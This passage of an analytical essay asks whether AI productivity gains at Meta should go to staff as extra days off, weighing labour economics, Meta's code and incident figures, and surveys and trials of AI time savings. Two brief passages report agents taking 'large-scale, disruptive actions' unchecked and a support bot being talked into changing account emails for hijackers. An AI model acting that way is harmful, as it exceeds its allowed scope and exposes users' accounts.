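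TechSpot objected that Altman seemed to have satisfying, creative careers in mind, and that people in monotonous jobs would surely choose to work fewer hours for the same pay. The objection is strong if the claim is about everybody, but weaker if it is about Meta's engineers, except those Meta had moved to writing training puzzles.

Executives may also be poor judges of how much work other people want. Huang says he works seven days a week, from waking until sleeping (Fortune, 2025). Explaining why AI would make everyone busier, he said, "I'm always waiting for work to get done because I've got more ideas." In a company the size of Nvidia, other people do most of that work. In April 2026 he told a Stanford audience that AI agents are "harassing you, micromanaging you, and you're busier than ever" (Fortune, 2026). He meant this as good news, because people were attempting things they had never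 imagined, but not everyone would enjoy working that way.

Someone who loves their job may enjoy 36 hours of it a week and still prefer a free afternoon to another four hours of work. Bosworth's defenders can fairly say that a company should not force time off on people who would rather build, but if days off are optional, those people can leave them unused.

Bosworth himself has described the appeal of that free afternoon. In the interview with Kantrowitz, published the same month as the staff session, he predicted that the major benefit of AI for most people would be more time with those they love, and said that being more effective at work could mean less time away from family. He said that thanks to AI he was "spending more time not having to be at my computer". He may spend some of that time thinking about products, and his prediction was about most people over the long run, not Meta's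 leave policy. But an employee who had heard the interview could reasonably have thought that a few extra days off were the sort of thing he had in mind.

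## The case for giving workers some of the saved time

Bosworth predicted that AI would leave most people more time for those they love, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants employers to guarantee that time. Sanders told Joe Rogan in June 2025 that when AI makes a worker more productive, the employer should cut the working week to 32 hours "instead of throwing you out on the street", according to Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025). He also told Rogan that technology should benefit everyone, "not just the people who own the technology", according to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders says productivity-boosting AI should mean 4-day workweeks, not layoffs*.

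Juliet Schor, a Boston College sociologist who studies companies that move to a four-day week, made much the same case to a Senate committee that October (Schor, 2025). The United Auto Workers, the Service Employees International Union and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, endorse a bill for a 32-hour workweek that Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced in September 2026, according to *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, a release from Sanders's office.

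OpenAI, a less obvious supporter, published a paper in April 2026 that proposed, among other policy ideas, encouraging employers and unions to try a 32-hour week with no loss of pay while keeping output and service levels constant. Employers would then turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, "bankable paid time off, or both", according to the paper as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Paid time off that employees can save up is close to what the Meta employee wanted.

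OpenAI describes the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory". Many readers questioned the company's motives, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a …* (2026). OpenAI's paper makes suggestions about public policy, so it is weak evidence of what the company would give its own staff. Still, the idea of trading AI gains for time off is harder to dismiss as silly when a leading seller of AI has proposed it.

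### Who produces the gain and who carries the risk

An AI tool saves time only if employees work out which tasks it can do, check its output and change how they work. At Meta, employees also supplied training data. If the tools succeed, some of those employees may lose their jobs. Shareholders take risks too, but they can spread their money over many companies, while most employees have one job.

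Schor told the senators that "most companies can implement AI without worker input, and without sharing the gains". The record on pay gives her some support. Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*, cites figures from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, showing that productivity has risen by roughly 90% since 1979 and typical hourly pay by about 33%. Sanders's office says wages are lower than they were 53 years ago. That claim probably rests on a different measure of wages, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Engineers at Meta are also far from typical workers, since they are well paid and receive shares.

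Meta can answer that salaries already pay employees for their contribution, including their help with new tools, and that it paid severance to the people it laid off. Fairness seems to entitle workers to part of the gain, but it doesn't determine how much.

Campaigners also make a more practical argument. According to Axios, they say workers who expect to get some time back will welcome AI and find creative ways to use it. Telling a manager at Meta about saved time could lead to a colleague losing their job, but staff would have a reason to report it if the company promised them some of it back. They would still have to trust Meta not to use the reports to shrink their team, and a few days off would hardly make up for that risk so soon after the May layoffs.

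### Keynes and the long fall in working hours

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. He thought three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week might then be enough. He expected people to still want some work to feel content, so he proposed making the remaining work "as widely shared as possible".

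Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which come from wanting to be above others. He expected growth to satisfy absolute needs fairly soon, but accepted that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable". Altman, who said that people always want more and care how they compare with others, puts much more weight on relative needs than Keynes did. With four years left in Keynes's hundred-year forecast, Altman is clearly closer to being right about working hours.

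Keynes was right that richer people would work less, but wrong about how much less. Two effects of higher pay explain why. Suppose someone earns $50 an hour for 40 hours, or $2,000 a week, and a rise in productivity lifts their pay to $55.50 an hour. An hour off now costs them $5.50 more, which is a reason to work longer (the substitution effect). But they can now earn the old $2,000 in about 36 hours, so they can better afford to take time off (the income effect).

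Theory alone can't determine which effect is stronger. Fukui's simple model for economics students, in *Labor Supply Across Countries and Over Time* (2026), makes hours proportional to hourly pay raised to the power (1 − σ)/(σ + ν). σ measures how fast extra spending loses its appeal, and ν measures how fast extra work becomes unpleasant. If σ is greater than 1, the income effect is stronger and hours fall as pay rises. Fukui puts the long-run American fall in hours at about 0.4% a year and productivity growth at about 2%, which makes the exponent roughly −0.2. A 10% rise in pay would then cut hours by about 2%.

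Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, also found that hours worked per person fell by a little under half a percent a year across 25 countries between 1870 and 1998. They attribute this to the income effect of higher wages, which leads people to work less, slightly outweighing the substitution effect, which leads them to work more. They call Keynes "wildly off quantitatively" but right qualitatively. A full-time American week was about 47 hours in 1930, so reaching the 15 hours he predicted within a century would have required a fall of about 1.1% a year, more than twice the rate in their data.

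Lottery wins are a cleaner test of the income effect because a prize makes people richer without changing their hourly pay. Fukui reports a study by Golosov and colleagues of 90,731 American winners, who earned 52 cents less from work for every extra dollar of unearned income. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites research by Cesarini and colleagues on Swedish winners, who earned only about 10 cents less. The estimates are far apart, but winners in both countries used some of the money to work less. In the American study, winners from the top quarter of incomes gave up the most earnings, 67 cents per dollar, though high earners make 67 cents in less time. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people, or at least successful people, don't want the time back.

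### The flatter American record

The United States fits the long-run pattern poorly after 1950. Boppart and Krusell found no trend in annual hours per working-age person between 1950 and 2013, and they treat the country as an exception. They explain the lack of a trend by the growing share of people in work. Weekly hours per worker kept falling, by about 0.2% a year from 1970 to 2015. AEI's *America Is Still Working* finds that annual hours per worker also fell 9% between 1939 and 1959, even though the total amount of work rose.

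Schor, by contrast, cites a rise in average annual hours from 1,611 in 1977 to 1,861 in 2023. Annual hours can rise even if the workweek gets slightly shorter, because people can work more weeks in the year. The annual figure is more relevant to someone asking for vacation days.

Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, raise a bigger problem for the idea that growth brings leisure on its own. Using labour surveys from 160 countries, they found that income explains only a small part of the difference in working hours. American adults aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and average almost the same today. Men now do less paid work and women do more, and the two changes roughly cancel out. A couple in which both partners work 38 hours has less free time than the shorter individual week suggests, though the figures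 leave out housework, which may have changed too.

Young and old people work less in richer countries, but Gethin and Saez attribute this mainly to schools and pensions. For everyone else, they say rules on working time, overtime and paid leave play a large role. In their earlier paper, *Global Working Hours* (2025), the link between high taxes and short hours disappeared once they controlled for such rules and for the size of the formal economy. Schor gives a similar account of the United States. She told Boston College that the country led the world in cutting hours for about a century, and she says this changed in the 1980s and 1990s, when unions were losing power.

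Boppart and Krusell emphasise people's desire for shorter hours as they get richer, while Gethin and Saez emphasise the rules that let them work less. The two explanations are compatible, since voters and unions press for shorter hours partly because they can afford them. The history therefore supports taking part of a productivity gain as free time, but it gives no reason to expect employees to get that time if nobody asks for it.

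### What a day off costs

The Meta employee asked for far less than the four-day week most campaigners want. A year has 260 weekdays, or about 227 working days after 21 days of leave and 12 holidays. One extra day off is 0.44% of those working days. Three days are 1.3%, or 1.2% of all 260 weekdays.

An employee who works 224 days instead of 227 has to produce 1.3% more per hour to get as much done, which takes about half an hour of saved time a week. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 without reducing output takes 25% more per hour (40 / 32 = 1.25) and removes about 45 working days a year, 15 times as many as three Meta Days would. Even Schor doesn't expect AI to make this possible for everyone soon. Sataua reports her 2026 estimate that AI could allow 35 million American workers, 28% of the workforce, to move to 32 hours within a decade.

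Schor has also calculated the share of productivity growth that countries have used to shorten working hours since 1973. The table applies her shares, and the long-run share implied by Fukui's figures, to the example of a team that becomes 11% more productive.

| Country and period | Share of productivity growth taken as time | Extra days off a year from an 11% gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1973–2019 | Under 8% | Under 2 |
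| United Kingdom, 1973–2019 | 13% | About 3 |
| United States, long run | About 20% | About 5 |
| Germany, Netherlands, Italy and France, 1973–2019 | 25–38% | 6 to 9 |

Giving workers three days off would use about an eighth of the gain, and Meta would keep the rest for building products. That eighth is a larger share than American workers have taken as time off over the past half-century, but close to the British share. Whether Meta should agree depends on how much time AI has actually saved. If its staff were only 2% more productive, three days would use two-thirds of the gain, and Bosworth would have a much better reason to refuse.

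### Sharing hours to save jobs

Schor argues that shorter hours helped earlier workers keep their jobs when machines took over their tasks. In rich countries, the average worker worked about 3,000 hours in 1870 and 2,000 in 1970. At 2,000 hours each, three people do the work that two would do at 3,000. She warned the Senate that if AI raises productivity and the workweek stays the same length, layoffs will follow, and she asked why employers would "keep more employees whose work is disappearing".

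Unions made this argument long before ChatGPT. Richard Trumka, then head of the AFL-CIO, called shorter weeks necessary to "free up jobs for more people" in an article published by Portside. The economist Alex Tabarrok recently made a similar point about AI in Lichtenberg (2026), *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, saying that less work could mean a shorter week or a longer retirement instead of unemployment. In the headline, 40% unemployment and a three-day week are "the same thing". If ten people who each worked five days a week now have only 30 days of work between them, six can keep working five days or all ten can work three. The total is the same either way, but four people lose all their wages unless the group shares the remaining work.

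Economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, starts with the country's 150 million workers at 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours. He supposes that AI raises productivity by a third and says the same output would then take 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker. But cutting the total to 180 billion would require a 50% rise in productivity. A rise of a third leaves about 203 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker. His conclusion still holds, since by his figures Germans already work about 1,330 hours a year.

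These calculations all assume that output stays constant. If cheaper production leads people to buy more, the extra demand can keep everyone busy at the old hours. Bosworth makes a similar argument when he says Meta has plenty left to build, but that is hard to reconcile with the layoffs. Higher productivity is a poor reason to lay people off if Meta has more useful work than hours to do it, and if useful work is running short, the company can give workers some days off.

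Meta could say that its spending on chips and data centres had left it short of money, not work. In that case, sharing hours would have helped only if pay fell too. Instead of laying off a tenth of its staff, Meta could in principle have put everyone on a 36-hour week at 90% of their pay. Many employees would have hated that. Schor told SAP that there is "tremendous resistance" to forced cuts in income, and that people leave when an employer imposes a 20% cut. A shorter week at full pay would not reduce payroll. The argument for work-sharing is therefore strong for a government worried about mass unemployment but weaker for a company trying to cut costs, and three days a year would save very few jobs either way.

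### Free time that output figures miss

If a team uses an 11% productivity gain to work 36 hours a week instead of 40, national output doesn't change, but each member gets four more free hours a week. Anyone who judges AI by output alone will miss this benefit.

Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, made the point less technically in a 2024 speech, saying that people at the end of their lives wish "they had more time" (Fortune, 2024). He also cited Keynes.

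Some workers say they value an extra day off at more than a day's pay. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) describes a four-day week trial in which 42% of employees said they would need a raise of 26% to 50% to go back to five days, and 13% said no amount would be enough. A fifth day is 25% more work than four, so a 25% raise would pay for it at their usual hourly rate. But these employees did not have to act on their answers, and their companies had chosen to join the trial.

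The case for reinvestment already depends on users' free time being valuable. Saving a billion people ten seconds each is good mainly because they can spend those seconds on something else. It would be odd to count their time and ignore the engineer's. Counting both may still favour the users, but it means that building a dull feature nobody wanted is a real loss of the engineer's time, even if the engineer would have been at the desk anyway.

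### Why not just pay people more?

An economist might object that time off is a clumsy reward. If productivity rises, Meta could pay everyone more and let each person decide whether to spend the money on a bigger house, an unpaid month off or early retirement. That would suit people who prefer money better than a compulsory holiday would, while still letting others take time off.

This works well only if employees can choose their hours, and often they can't. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle* (2022), a theoretical paper, summarises research in which jobs have fairly rigid hours, so a worker who wants different hours may have to find a new job. The search is costly, and a Meta engineer who changes jobs could lose promised shares. A 1.3% raise doesn't do much for a worker who wants shorter hours if no available job has 1.3% fewer hours.

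Asking for less work can also damage a career, because an employee who requests unpaid leave may look less committed than colleagues who don't, even if they would all like the time off. Bosworth's jibe about career strategy illustrates the problem. When the whole company gets the same days off, nobody has to reveal that they want them.

Preferences differ, however. In a 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, Schawbel asked how many days people would work if their pay stayed the same. Four days was the most popular answer, at 34%, but 28% chose five. Only 4% wanted to stop working. A four-day week for everyone would force some people to take time off they hadn't asked for, and would probably annoy the engineers who most enjoy building things.

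Meta could avoid most of this by letting employees choose between three days off and a 1.3% bonus. Each would cost about the same in salary, roughly $2,600 for someone paid $200,000. OpenAI's paper is compatible with a similar choice, since it proposes "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity alongside the shorter week. An optional scheme would bring back some of the pressure not to look lazy, but Meta already offers two choice days a year, and adding three more would be a small change.

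A harder objection is that Meta's engineers need the time less than other people do. *Sanders Introduces Bill to Guarantee Paid Vacation for U.S. Workers* (2026), a release from Sanders's office, says that nearly one in four American workers gets no paid vacation. Sanders introduced the bill on 6 August, two days before The Next Web's story about Bosworth, and it would guarantee full-time workers two weeks. Meta's staff already have more than three times that, counting holidays. Someone who wants the gains from AI to be shared could reasonably give them low priority. But if Meta refuses them three days, the company keeps those hours, and a warehouse worker gets no more vacation than before.

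## How much time AI has saved, at Meta and elsewhere

Bosworth and the employee who asked about Meta Days both assumed that AI had saved Meta's staff some time. It probably had, but there is no public figure for how much. The internal numbers that reached the press are counts of code changes, features and incidents, and converting them into hours takes a lot of guesswork. Outside Meta, American workers reported savings in late 2024 that averaged about half an hour a week across everyone with a job. Studies found that experienced software developers lost time with the AI tools of early 2025 and probably saved time with those of late 2025.

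### What Meta's figures count

The Reuters investigation in August made four internal figures public, each a change from a year earlier.

| What Meta counted | Change | Where the figure appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | Bosworth's post, early June 2026 |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% | Bosworth's post, early June 2026 |
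| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | Other internal posts |
| Staff time spent resolving those incidents | +70% | Other internal posts |

*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the investigation, separates the figures in Bosworth's post from the rest. Meta declined to comment on the data.

Cornelißen treats the first two rows as the start and end of one process, in which code production more than tripled, features grew by about a third, and the rest was held up in between. The figures don't quite support that, because the first row covers only the systems that Meta's own engineers build on, and much of that work was never meant to reach users as a feature. A faster database can help every app without appearing in the second row. Still, infrastructure exists to support products, and such a wide gap suggests that a lot of the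 extra code has had no effect users would notice, at least not yet.

A 36% rise in features is also a good result by most standards, and it roughly fits what Meta told investors on a call in January 2026. Chief financial officer Susan Li said then that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying on the same call that "a single, very talented person" could now finish projects that used to need big teams. The June figures look bad mainly when compared with the 220% and with a plan to cut some teams by 60%.

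None of the four is a measure of hours saved. If staff numbers and hours stayed the same and each change was as big a job as before, the rise in features would imply that AI saves 26% of the week, or about 10.6 hours out of 40 (1 − 1/1.36), and the rise in infrastructure changes would imply 69%, or 27.5 hours. The assumption about job size is the weak one, because agents may split a job into many small changes or make tidy-ups that no engineer would have bothered with by hand.

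Counts of features also give every change the same weight. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li described the company's largest single-release improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, which raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. That is a lot of extra visits at Instagram's size, but a count of features could give it no more weight than a new button.

The fourth figure, a 70% rise in time spent on major incidents, is the only one measured in time, and it represents a loss. Its importance depends on how much time engineers spent on these incidents before, which hasn't been published. If they spent 5% of a 40-hour week, the rise takes another 1.4 hours, which would cancel most of the 2.2 hours that the typical AI user reported saving in the St. Louis Fed's survey. If they spent 1%, it takes about 17 minutes.

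AI probably caused some of the extra incidents, but how many is unclear. Infrastructure teams reported warning signs in March as AI-generated code increased. An internal post in April said that unchecked agents were performing "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", according to The Next Web. Both warnings came before the May layoffs, so the layoffs could not have caused those problems. But the reassignments that Orosz described were also moving experienced engineers off infrastructure teams. That would make faults slower to fix, and staff time per incident rose by about 21% (1.70 / 1.40).

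The best-known incident is weak evidence about AI-written code. In June, hackers took over Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House page, by asking Meta's new AI support bot to change the accounts' email addresses. The bot should not have had that power, which would have been just as dangerous if people had written all its code.

Incidents rose much less than infrastructure changes did, so the number of incidents per change fell by more than half (1.40 / 3.20 = 0.44). This reflects better on the agents than the rise in incidents alone. Users, however, notice outages rather than the number of changes between them. For them, incidents and new features grew at about the same rate.

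### Why more code can bring few extra features

Writing code is only part of the work of building a feature. In a hypothetical example, a feature takes 40 hours of people's time, with 12 spent writing code and 28 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing, coordinating with other teams and fixing faults.

| | Writing code | Everything else | Total hours | Features per year (before = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
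| Before AI | 12 | 28 | 40 | 100 |
| Code written three times as fast | 4 | 28 | 32 | 125 |
| The same, with 4 extra hours of review and repair | 4 | 32 | 36 | 111 |
| Code written instantly, with no extra review | 0 | 28 | 28 | 143 |

Tripling the speed of coding gives 25% more features, and making it instant gives only 43% more. Four extra hours of checking and repair cancel half the time saved by tripling the speed.

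Code review at Meta came under this sort of pressure. Nagappan (2026) reports in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, while the number of significant lines per human-submitted change rose 105.9%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines as a year before (1.51 × 2.06). A reviewer who had spent five hours a week reading colleagues' code would need more than 15 to read it all at the same pace. In practice, people skim or the code waits, and the share of changes that got a timely review fell.

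Coordination causes delays that a table of working hours doesn't show. Two teams that change a shared system three times as often will interfere with each other more often. A feature may also have to wait for a privacy check or another team's release. Faster coding doesn't shorten that wait, so the feature can reach users on the same day as before even though its engineer finished early.

*How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem from inside a Meta team. The small team used an AI agent to build Forum, a standalone app for Facebook groups. They counted a change as a success if it built correctly, passed its tests and survived review, and did not count lines of code. Guo, Luo and colleagues write that when the automatic checks are weak, the bottleneck moves from writing code to "reviewing code that looks finished and isn't".

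To fix this, the team made the agent check its own work first. Engineers wrote much more precise specifications, because an agent fails on ambiguities that a person would resolve by intuition. The agent then planned, coded, built and tested in a loop, while other agents used the live app as a person would and reported anything that had broken. An engineer still signed off on each shipped result, with the test results and recordings attached. This may save a lot of review time, but the team had to spend time on specifications and checks that it hadn't needed before.

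Meta has also automated part of the review itself. Nagappan's system, RADAR, sorts changes by who or what wrote them, scores their risk, has a language model review them and runs fixed checks before letting the safer ones through. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were later undone a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. These comparisons are skewed in RADAR's favor because it is designed to pick out low-risk changes. The median time spent in review fell by 35%, but a change may spend much of that time waiting in a queue. Shortening the wait gets features out sooner but doesn't necessarily save anyone working time.

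Spotify has had the same problem. Its engineers more than doubled the number of changes they merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company then reviewed its quality controls and changed how it tests software, monitors it and reverses bad releases. Bosworth's figures date from the middle of a similar adjustment to agents. Companies may need to do this kind of work only once, and if so, the gain in features should grow when they finish it.

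### Whether agents improved after July

At a town hall on 2 July, around the time of Bosworth's exchange about vacation, Zuckerberg said agents had not "accelerated" as he expected. He also told staff that the company's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", according to *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. He forecast benefits within three to six months, which means between early October 2026 and early January 2027.

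Bosworth was measuring the agents against very high expectations. He said that when executives planned the restructuring in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and his top people worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. Agents could fall well short of those expectations and still save an engineer several hours a week. His remark therefore gives good reason to doubt that Meta could do without 60% of a team, but much less reason to doubt that it could spare people for three days a year.

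Four weeks later he sounded more cheerful, telling investors on 29 July that AI was "helping our teams build new experiences and ship faster" and naming three new apps, Instagram Instants, Forum and Seller. The change of tone probably has more to do with the audience than with any improvement in the agents. In early July he was explaining a rough reorganisation to the people who had gone through it, whereas now he was defending the spending to shareholders. Most of the work on those apps must also have come before the town hall, so they aren't evidence that agents got better after it.

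The evidence from the autumn is more relevant but thin. Guo and colleagues published their account of Forum on 15 October, and they call agents that run the whole cycle under supervision a target, "not a finished state". Two weeks later, *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) described how Meta uses language models at full scale to write tests meant to catch bugs in new code before it goes live. Meta needs better checks because of its review problem, and they make an improvement more likely.

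With its October results, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as saying that its investments were "paying off" and that it was seeing "velocity across the board". He gave no figure for velocity. An update to Bosworth's June figures would be the obvious way to test the claim, but none has been made public. Zuckerberg's wording in July was also broad, because "benefits" from AI investments could include better-targeted ads, which don't save staff time.

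In early December, the deadline for his forecast was about a month away. The forecast looks plausible, since coding models improved a great deal in the second half of the year and Meta was building the checks that its agents had lacked. But there is no public evidence yet that features have started to catch up with code, or that incidents have fallen. The 36% figure covers the year to early June, so Meta's agents may now be able to deliver more.

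### What workers say they save

The St. Louis Fed's figure of 5.4% of hours comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In a national survey in November 2024, they asked Americans who had used generative AI at work in the previous week how much longer the same work would have taken without it. The 5.4% is the average for those users. Across all workers, most of whom hadn't used AI that week, the saving was 1.4% of hours, or about 34 minutes each.

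The three economists repeated the survey in August 2025 and found a saving of 1.6% across all workers, or about 38 minutes a week. The increase is small for nine months in which the tools improved a lot. But both surveys cover the whole workforce, and in 2024 most people who used AI at work were typing questions into a chatbot. By the second survey, agents that could work unattended were only starting to spread among programmers. Neither result is good evidence of how much time an engineer can save with a 2026 coding agent.

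Even so, these savings are big enough to matter for Meta Days. Over a year, three days off average out to about half an hour a week per employee. American workers in 2024 were already saving slightly more than that on average, though most of them probably didn't use AI in a given week. Meta's engineers use AI far more than the average worker, so it would be surprising if they saved less, before subtracting the time they lose to reviews and incidents.

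### METR's studies of developers

Surveys depend on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI, and the research organisation METR found that experienced developers could be badly wrong about this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

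Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The uncertainty was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but even the low end is far from what the developers believed.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because it was measured in a few people who knew their code extremely well and used models that are several generations old. The gap between the time people believed they had saved and the measured result may persist, because it depends more on people's judgement than on the tools. Waiting for an AI to finish may feel easier than typing, so people could easily assume the work took less time.

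Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and many more developers. It published early results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Among developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't prove that AI saved time.

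The true saving was probably larger than these averages. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had left some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and those would tend to be the tasks where AI helped most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data gave only weak evidence of how much.

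Another METR exercise from February 2026 gives a far higher number. It used a language model to estimate how long people would have needed to do the work in more than 5,000 Claude Code sessions, which seven of METR's technical staff ran in January. Depending on the person, the tasks would have taken roughly 1.5 to 13 times as long without the agent. METR treats this as an upper bound because people give an agent the tasks it does well, along with some they would otherwise have skipped. Doing those extra tasks saves no time, even if the results are useful.

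### Speed, time and output

These studies disagree in large part because they measured different things. METR's trials measured how long a single task takes with and without AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming asked how much time AI saved people over a whole week, which also depends on how many of their tasks AI can help with. If an agent halves coding time, someone who codes for ten hours a week saves five hours, while a manager who never codes saves none.

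When one person saves time, someone else can also lose it. Suppose an engineer finishes a change three hours early, but a colleague spends an extra hour reviewing it and another loses half an hour when it breaks something. The engineer will truthfully report saving three hours, though the team has saved only an hour and a half. A survey only about people's own tasks could miss this, and so could a trial that stops timing when the developer finishes. Judging by Meta's figures for review and incidents, colleagues can lose a lot of time this way.

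Time savings are even less directly tied to a firm's output, which depends on what people do with the hour and a half and on whether customers want the result. Output also changes for reasons unrelated to staff time. Meta's revenue was 26% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although its workforce had shrunk since the start of the year. But much of the recent growth comes from higher ad prices. In the second quarter, the average ad cost 12% more than a year before, and Meta showed 14% more ads.

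Meta's costs rose 68% in the third quarter and its operating income fell 37%, which Gerut attributes to legal settlements and AI spending. Meta's staff have become much more productive as measured by revenue per employee and much less productive as measured by profit per employee, but neither figure measures how many hours an engineer saved.

A company can therefore save time with AI even if no one can trace much change in its output to AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar pattern in Denmark, where workers reported saving time with chatbots but their recorded hours and pay barely changed.

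## Where saved time goes when no one allocates it

Bosworth hoped Meta's staff would put their extra time into more work. Research on AI in other workplaces suggests that people mostly do this without being asked. It shows little sign that workers go home earlier or earn more, and in some jobs the working day may have grown longer. Some workers seem to take part of the time as longer breaks, possibly without their employers noticing.

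### Danish workers moved on to other tasks

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have unusually good data on what happens to saved time. Their latest survey, from late 2024, drew about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. It covered 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers. About a fifth of the people they invited took part. They could match each person's answers to monthly records of earnings and hours through Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office.

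Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the paper, put the average time saving at 3%, or about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. Some chatbot users gave more than one answer about where that time went: about 85% said they moved it to other tasks, and about 30% spent more time on the tasks that had become quicker. Fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure.

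Chatbots also created some of the work that filled the time. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, compared with roughly 17% where employers had active programmes. Checking AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

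Humlum and Vestergaard compared the pay and hours of chatbot users with those of similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After allowing for that gap, the economists found no change in users' earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Earnings did not rise even for people who reported saving more than an hour a day. In the survey, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

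Employers may be reluctant to raise pay for gains from a tool they never endorsed, though workers whose employers promoted chatbots also earned no more. Workers may accept the same pay because the job has become easier or more interesting. Or they may overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's study did.

A limit of 2% is fairly loose when the average saving is 3%. If users had taken a third of the saved time off, their hours would have fallen by only 1%, too little for the study to detect. Official records probably also miss unpaid evening work and slow afternoons, especially for salaried staff. And the data end in December 2024, when few people had agents that could work unattended.

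Chatbot users who switched occupations did see their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and they tended to move into jobs where chatbots were more useful. But people often switch because the new job pays better, so AI may have caused little of the difference.

### Korean workers may have taken longer breaks

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports different results from a survey of 5,512 workers in South Korea, conducted for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Suh and Oh asked about time and output separately, so they could check whether people who saved more time also produced more. AI users saved 3.8% of their working time on average, but time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008). Breaks and idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work. Suh and Oh conclude that workers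 took the savings mainly as leisure on the job.

"Mainly" may be too strong. If people had stayed at work as long as before and spent the whole saving on breaks, the increase should have been well above 1.3 points, so some of the time probably went elsewhere. The output figures are also rough. Respondents rated their current output against a pre-AI level of 100, and 36% of users said it had fallen. This is surprising for a tool that saves time, and suggests that many people struggled with the question. Random errors in the answers would pull the correlation towards zero even if the time savings raised output.

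The Danish and Korean surveys also measured breaks differently. The Koreans reported their total and active hours, and the economists calculated breaks from the difference. The Danes had to say what they did with the saved time, and it is easier to tell an official survey that you moved on to other work than that you rested. The Danish figure of under 10% is therefore probably too low.

Longer breaks still benefit workers. Suh and Oh found that people who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even after allowing for changes in output. But ten spare minutes in an afternoon aren't enough to visit family, and a manager who notices them can assign more work.

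### Less email, the same meetings

A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from the kind of person who chooses to use it, which surveys can't do. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. The researchers tracked everyone's use of that software for six months, so the results don't depend on anyone's memory.

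| Hours per week | Before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Change for regular users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside normal hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
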